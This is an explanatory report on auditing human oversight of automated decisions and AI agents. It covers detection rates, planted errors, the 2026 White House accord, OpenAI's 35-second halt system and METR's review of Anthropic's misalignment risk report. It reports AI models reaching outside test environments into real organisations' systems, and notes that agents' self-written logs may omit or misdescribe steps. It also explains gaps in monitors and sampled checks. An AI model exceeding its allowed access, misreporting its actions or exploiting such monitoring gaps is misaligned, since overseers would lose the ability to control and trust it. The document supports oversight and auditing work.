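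Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring whether an overseer catches errors with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. Suppose a program produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. The overseer catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

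| | Overseer flags it | Overseer accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 16 hits | 4 misses | 20 |
| Correct output | 98 false alarms | 882 correct acceptances | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Two rates describe this performance:

- hit rate H = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80
- false alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct acceptances) = 98 ÷ 980 = 0.10

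Simpler measures are misleading when errors are rare. The overseer judges 898 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, but someone who accepted everything without looking would get 980 right. The overseer agrees with the program 88.6 per cent of the time, but someone who flagged 114 outputs at random would have the same rate of agreement and catch about two of the 20 errors. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers followed the recommendation of Viogén, a Spanish program that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Like the rate of reversals under Article 22, that figure alone does not show whether the officers were checking the recommendations.

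An overseer's usefulness depends on what happens after an output is flagged. If the overseer reverses every flagged output, the number of wrong results rises from 20 to 102: the 4 missed errors plus 98 correct outputs that were reversed. Reversing them all is worthwhile only if letting an error through does at least six times as much harm as reversing a correct output. If a colleague reviews all 114 flagged outputs and judges them correctly, only the 4 missed errors remain.

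The two rates also allow an assessor to separate the overseer's ability from their caution. Each output strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, then:

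- sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12
- response threshold c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive threshold means that the overseer leans towards accepting. An overseer with a sensitivity of 2.12 could produce any of these results just by being more or less cautious:

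| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct outputs flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 11 | 20 |
| 10% | 80% | 16 | 98 |
| 30% | 95% | 19 | 294 |

A standard that only sets a minimum share of errors caught would reward overseers who flag the most, or providers that fill the screen with warnings, so it also needs a limit on false alarms. The right balance depends on the work. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* favours flagging more readily when a system checks pills, because a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss could lead to a dispensing error.

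### Planted errors and sample sizes

To calculate a detection rate, an assessor has to know which outputs were wrong, and one way to know is to plant the errors. If the overseer catches all of 29 planted errors, the sawmill's formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the detection rate is at least 90 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence requires the overseer to catch all of 299 planted errors.

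The overseer in the example, who catches 80 per cent of errors, would pass the shorter test about once in 650 attempts. But a good overseer could easily fail it too. Someone who catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row. An assessor could instead plant 46 errors and allow one miss, which gives the same confidence and raises that person's chance of passing to 32 per cent. Reliably separating good overseers from mediocre ones requires even longer tests.

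According to Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, NASA requires inspectors of critical parts in crewed spacecraft to be able to detect 90 per cent of flaws, with 95 per cent confidence. One approved test uses at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a single size, a number NASA has long used for testing people who look for cracks in metal. The inspector also examines specimens without flaws, because someone who reported a crack in every specimen would otherwise score perfectly. NASA's standard sets no limit on false calls, but the guidebook uses 1 per cent in its examples.

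The result holds only for the flaw size tested. For an AI system, the equivalent of flaw size is how hard an error is to notice. A doctor who catches 29 insulin doses that are ten times too high might still miss one that is 20 per cent too high, so an assessor has to specify the difficulty of the planted errors as well as their number.

Testing every inspector is expensive, so for common methods NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that qualified inspectors should be able to find, without requiring each inspector to prove it. Prosser (2023), a NASA specialist in these inspections, traces the sizes partly to a large test programme for the Space Shuttle in the early 1970s. Its aim was to choose sizes at which 95 per cent of inspectors would meet the detection requirement. Inspectors who use other methods must be tested individually and retested periodically.

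This is a good model for combining experiments with checklists. A provider could test a large group of overseers on its hiring software and publish which kinds of error they reliably caught, at what workload and after what training. An inspector could then check whether an employer's recruiters have the same workload and training. But while a crack in a given metal looks much the same from one decade to the next, a software update may change the errors an AI system makes, so the provider would need a rule for when an update invalidates the old results.

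Planted errors also have to be rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found fewer targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when targets appeared in 2 per cent of images instead of 50 per cent. They had become less willing to report a target. An overseer who sees 29 errors in one afternoon may therefore do much better than on an ordinary day. To keep the error rate at 2 per cent, the assessor would have to spread the 29 errors over 1,450 outputs. If the overseer reviews 50 outputs a day, the test takes 29 working days, and the 299-error version takes more than a year.

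### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports already run this kind of test during normal work. A technique called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fake and records the result. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the technique. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

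This has all five parts of an auditable requirement. The screeners don't know when the next fake is coming, and they are tested during ordinary shifts. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep overseers of automated decisions alert. The Spanish guideline on the AI Act would confine deliberate errors to a test environment because they might cause real ones, but airports avoid this by revealing the fake at once. A hiring program could do the same by cancelling a planted ranking as soon as the recruiter responds. For an insulin pump, the Spanish restriction still seems right, because a fault in the cancelling mechanism could kill the patient.

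Some of the fake images are recognisably artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88 per cent. After correcting for how the sample was drawn, the researchers found that 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in a tray and only 8 per cent for bags. The screeners had just had an hour's instruction in what to look for, and they considered only 14 per cent of the images artificial when asked for their general impression. Still, a screener who learns to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

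The score is also only a hit rate and doesn't count false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would get full marks. People would soon notice the queue this caused, but the delay may be much harder to notice when recruiters or benefits officers flag too many files.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had not submitted their screeners' test results for 2009 to 2014. One reason, according to a GAO summary, was that incompatible software did not upload the results automatically. The summary now lists the recommendation to fix this as implemented.

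A subtler weakness is that planted targets change the behaviour they measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L, and only 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards, the students also found more of the Ts in the other displays, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment, students searched for a T or an O, and detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays.

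Searching for letters, as the students did, is very different from reading case files, so the result may not carry over to officials. If it does, a company that plants errors only during an audit will overestimate the share of errors its overseers catch during the rest of the year. It should either plant errors all year or expect overseers to miss more of them when it stops. The planted errors should also vary, because overseers who see only wrong dates of birth may get better at catching those without getting better at catching other errors.

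### Teachers who corrected an AI's marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, June 2026) reports an experiment in which people partly corrected errors that they believed an AI had made. The study showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong by three points. The student deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the five answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

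| Version | Average remaining error, "colleague" | Average remaining error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (8 deserved) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (2 deserved) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The teachers' review cut the supposed AI's error from three points to 1.6 or 1.8, but they were more willing to let a harsh mark stand if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the extra error at 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference. A school that tested its teachers only with lenient marks would have missed this problem.

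No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark. Teachers who had the list might have come close to the right mark on their own. If so, the suggestion made their marks worse, and their review only partly corrected this. The experiment therefore shows that teachers improved on the AI's mark, but it doesn't show that a teacher with the AI did better than a teacher alone, which is the most ambitious of the three levels that Gaube and colleagues describe.

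The averages don't give the share of errors caught either. An average remaining error of about 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers gave the right mark and half left the 5 unchanged, or that every teacher corrected half the error. An assessor would have to decide beforehand what counts as a catch, perhaps a final mark within one point of the correct one.

The task was also artificial, because each teacher judged a single exercise in an online survey and the list made the error obvious. Real marking is more ambiguous, and Goulas and colleagues think that time pressure and fatigue could make teachers either rely on the AI more or judge more independently. The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51 or confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Even so, an employer should not assume that the staff who like AI most will oversee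 it best.

The EDPS cites evidence that letting people experience a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. An employer that tried either measure would still have to count false alarms to find out whether its overseers had become better at judging the AI's output or just more suspicious of it.

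### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Nobody disputes that a planted gun is a gun, but people disagree about whether a hiring decision is unfair. As Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Suppose a job requires a licence, which 50 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants have. If the program selects everyone with a licence, it treats equally qualified people alike but selects men at a higher rate. An overseer who flags this scores a hit if fairness means equal selection rates, but a false alarm if it means equal treatment of the qualified.

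Langer and colleagues (2024) accept that signal detection theory can be applied to unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard. The hit rate then measures how well the overseer applies that standard, not whether the standard is right. This is a limit, but the licence requirement shares it, as does any rule that an official has to apply. Employers and public authorities already tell their staff what to treat as unfair. If they can't state it clearly enough to mark a test, they can hardly expect their overseers to apply it consistently.

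The choice of standard can still determine who passes. If two expert panels agree on only 80 per cent of the planted cases, an overseer who follows the first panel perfectly will score 80 per cent with the second. An assessor can check how much this matters by re-marking the test against another reasonable standard. Several teachers in the study by Goulas and colleagues had objected that a fair mark should take account of illness or learning difficulties, which the list of correct answers left out. In a similar check, the researchers moved the "fair" mark up or down by a point, and their main result held.

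Some tests of fairness don't require the assessor to know the right answer. An assessor could plant two applications, several weeks apart, that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's sex or ethnic origin. If the program ranks both low and the recruiter raises only one, the recruiter's review is faulty, whether or not the applications deserved a low rank. A single pair is little evidence of bias, since people are inconsistent anyway, but inconsistency would not easily explain a pattern across many pairs. The test would not detect a recruiter who is equally unfair to everyone.

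The greater danger is that companies will concentrate on whatever the test covers. If an overseer's score depends on catching wrong dates and miscalculated incomes, a doubtful judgement about someone's character may get less attention than before. An assessor should therefore report which kinds of error the test left out, so that nobody assumes a 95 per cent hit rate applies to all of them.

Other unfair decisions can't be detected by reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a program rejects 30 per cent of qualified women and 25 per cent of qualified men. Each rejection may look reasonable, and a recruiter who sees ten applications a day can't notice the gap, but an analyst with a thousand cases of each sex probably would. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to a separate layer of oversight, where people monitor results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. An assessor could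 test that layer by planting a gap of known size in a set of old records and checking whether the analyst reports it.

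## AI agents: audits of oversight before the terms are settled

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending email, and chooses most of those steps itself. During 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had reached outside their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. They have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before their minimum standards for those controls are due.

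### What the accord asks auditors to check

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as their developers want. The controls also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
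- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that problems are fixed.

An auditor can verify that a system is "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company designs its monitoring software to check one in every hundred of an agent's actions, and the software does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though the other 99 go unchecked. Such an audit verifies that the software follows its design without validating that the design is adequate for oversight.

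The four commitments also don't require anyone to watch an agent at work. The controls, monitoring and detection could all be software, so a company could get a favourable report without any human overseers.

| Words in the accord | What an auditor would still need to know |
|---|---|
| "robust internal controls" | How often a control may fail |
| "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" | Which other dangers count |
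| "unintended ways" | Who records what the company intended, and when |
| "independent" | Whether the auditor may sell the company other services |
| "any issues are remediated" | How soon, and who decides that a problem is fixed |

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but the gaps are real. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor. Gujarat's polluting plants chose theirs too, and many of those audits were false.

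### Auditors first, standards second

The deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the government's AI task force. By the end of the year, each company is due to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

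Hiring the auditor before the standards are settled can help because drafters often don't notice that a requirement is untestable until someone tries to test it. An auditor could tell them in January which standards can't be checked. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work, a conflict that Desai warns about. The company and the auditor may also agree on the scope of the audit before either knows what the standards will cover. The contract could solve this by letting the auditor widen the scope in February.

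The standards are internal, so each company may set its own. Two companies with identical controls could get opposite audit verdicts because one had promised more. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might reduce the differences.

The White House has also changed the description of the auditor's job. In its December statement, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor "monitor model safety". Monitoring safety means looking for dangerous behaviour every day, while assessing controls may involve only one visit a year. The statement also refers to models accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, where the accord uses "unintended". If a company knows its agents sometimes stray onto outside systems, that access is unintended but not unexpected, so the choice of word could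 decide whether an incident counts.

No one has announced a way to enforce the accord's commitments. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is an odd defence, because the accord relies on outside auditors to do something similar. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. That seems fair, since the companies had largely been judging their own technology, and the accord itself acknowledges that legislators may eventually turn its measures into law.

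### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that a central system can stop the model output of a job (a computing task that runs OpenAI's models) within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could test this claim, since it has a quantity and a threshold. The obvious test is to pick running jobs at random, order each to halt without warning and time the result. Nearly 3,000 successes in a row would support a 99.9 per cent success rate, and at 35 seconds each they would take only about 29 hours.

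The auditor would still have to define "stop", because a large file transfer started by a model may continue after the model itself stops producing output. The central system must also have a record of the job. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a 9 November post introducing a tool called Control Room as a way to "track and stop AI workloads". To check the tracking, an auditor could compare the list of jobs with separate records of which computers were busy.

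The larger gap is the time before the halt order. If an agent acts once every two seconds, it takes about 17 more actions in the 35 seconds after someone orders a halt. If nobody notices the problem for 20 minutes, it will already have taken 600 actions. About 97 per cent of the actions then happen before the period OpenAI measures, so cutting the halt time to one second would hardly help. The required time should include noticing the problem and deciding to stop, as it does for the sawmill operator and the nuclear crew.

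OpenAI has automated its response to one type of event, so that no person has to act. Models in training have no internet connection, and if monitoring detects that one has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Like the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, this safeguard has a defined trigger and a defined response. An auditor could test it by running a harmless program that contacts a designated outside address and recording how often the job stops. But the automatic stop covers only the event its designers specified, so a person or another system has to notice an agent that does damage without leaving the company's own network.

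OpenAI describes its safeguards as "defense in depth", a term that the US nuclear regulator decided not to define. The safeguards include training models to behave well, isolating them, blocking dangerous outputs and monitoring. An auditor can confirm that each one exists, but they amount to several layers only if they can't fail together. For example, one mistake in a network's settings could connect a model to the internet and cut off the monitor that should report the connection.

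### Reviewing a claim that risk is "low"

Anthropic made a much broader claim, that as of July 2026 the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't want. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it considered the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

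METR had no acceptance criterion to audit against, because "low" does not specify a number or an observable condition. One assessor might take it to mean a chance of one in a hundred and another one in a million. METR could usefully judge whether the conclusion was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, but another competent group could read the same report and disagree.

METR's doubt about the methods is more damaging than the missing number. A review process might report "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 per cent of the time when it is high. After a report of "low", someone who had thought the two equally likely should put the chance that the risk is low at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent they started with. These figures are invented, but a company could estimate real ones by giving its reviewers some models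 that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave and counting how many the reviewers identified.

METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. An assessor can test capabilities, for example by checking whether a model can complete a particular kind of cyberattack in any of 50 attempts. The result no longer applies once the company trains a stronger model. It is also not evidence that the company's oversight works, since a model that can't do much harm would be safe even with an inattentive overseer.

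METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that the public version of the report left out. There may be good security reasons to withhold them, but an outside assessor who saw only the public version would have been too optimistic. A narrower claim would be easier to audit, such as that the monitoring catches at least 90 per cent of planted misbehaviour of stated kinds, with no more than a stated rate of false alarms.

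### Too many actions and no fixed cue

The nuclear industry's method of timing operators works only if engineers know the cue, the right action and the deadline in advance, but a person overseeing an AI agent may have none of these.

The easiest difficulty to quantify is the volume of actions. If an agent took 2,000 actions in a working day and each took 15 seconds to check, an overseer would need more than eight hours to check them all. With ten such agents, the overseer would have 1.5 seconds per action. Dangerous actions may also be rare. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, the overseer of a single agent would see one about every five working days. Dangerous actions would then be 200 times rarer than the targets that people became reluctant to report in the visual search experiments.

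Companies can use software to select which of an AI agent's actions a person sees. The overseer is then alerted to possible danger, but depends on the software to flag it. If the software flags 90 per cent of dangerous actions and the overseer recognises 80 per cent of those, together they catch 72 per cent. An auditor who tests the overseer only with flagged actions will report 80 per cent. Auditors therefore have to plant test errors before the software makes its selection.

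It is harder to specify what the software should look for. An agent short of disk space might delete some old backups, and an hour later reorganise the customer database. Either step could be sensible, but together they leave the company unable to undo a mistake. The same action can also be harmless in one place and a crime in another. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes tests in which its models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Commands that would have been a legitimate exercise in a simulation became break-ins at real organisations.

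The deadline for human intervention also varies. An email can do harm as soon as it is sent, while a wrong setting may do none for weeks. A company can partly address this by listing irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and blocking them until a person approves. An auditor can test the block by trying each listed action without approval. The list will miss some dangerous actions, but two auditors should agree on whether the block works.

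### Approving a plan before the agent acts

A person can also review the agent's whole plan before it starts. For example, an agent that has to move customer records to a new system might propose twelve steps. The arrival of the plan is the overseer's cue to review it, and the overseer has as much time as the employer allows. An auditor can plant flawed plans among the real ones and calculate the overseer's hit rate and false alarm rate. The auditor can then apply the test that Baum and Laux proposed for decisions, by leaving the overseer out and checking whether the agent starts anyway.

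OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies a similar idea to the training of models. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring new complexity. An auditor could check that the document existed before the run continued, but whether its argument was good enough would remain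 a matter of judgement, as it partly is in aviation and nuclear power.

A plan may also be too vague to review. If the twelve steps lead to 300 actions, each step covers 25 on average, and "remove duplicate records" could mean deleting five records or five thousand. The agent may also depart from the plan when it runs into something unforeseen. The company can require new approval for every departure, and an auditor can look for unapproved ones by comparing the plan with the log. But if the company counts every small change as a departure, the overseer will soon be approving hundreds of actions again.

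In the Anthropic incidents, a reviewer who shared the models' belief that the targets were simulated would have had every reason to approve a plan to attack them. The evidence that the targets were real emerged only during the work, and the models discounted it. A better plan would have included a condition for stopping, such as any sign of a real organisation's data. An auditor could then plant such a sign in a test and see whether the agent stops and alerts a person.

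### What the records have to contain

A log that lists an agent's actions shows what the agent did, but an auditor of oversight needs to know what the overseer did. For each plan or action that went to a person, the record should include:

- the task and the limits that the agent was given
- what the agent proposed, and what it then did
- what the overseer could see, and for how long
- the overseer's decision and the time of any halt order
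- what happened afterwards, including any harm and whether anyone reversed it

With these entries, an auditor could calculate how long a problem lasted before someone noticed it, a figure missing from OpenAI's claim. The auditor could also see if an overseer had approved a forty-page plan in six seconds, which is too short a time to read it. A longer time would not prove that the overseer had read the plan, because they may have left the page open while doing something else.

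A month without interventions such as halt orders is also ambiguous, because the log looks the same whether nothing went wrong or nobody noticed a problem. Planted errors can distinguish these cases, provided that the record marks them as planted and includes the ones the overseer missed.

The log of an agent's actions should come from the system that carries out its commands. If the agent writes the summary itself, it may omit a step or describe it wrongly, and the auditor would be relying on the agent being audited. A complete log may have millions of entries, so the auditor has to draw a sample, and the company should not choose that sample. Logs can also contain customers' private data, which is a reason to control who reads them, but a company could also cite privacy to withhold the entries that matter.

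Desai proposes that an auditor's report should use defined criteria, explain its methods, disclose the auditor's commercial ties to the company and state which safeguards the audit did not cover. The auditor should also submit to an independent quality review. These are mostly process requirements, but they would let a reader see that an audit of how quickly an agent can be halted had not covered how quickly anyone notices a problem.

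Desai also welcomes a joint scheme from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Regular tests are better than a single inspection, but a company that updates its agent every month would still run two out of three versions untested. The record therefore also has to identify the agent's version, so that an auditor can tell whether a test result applies to the agent now in use.
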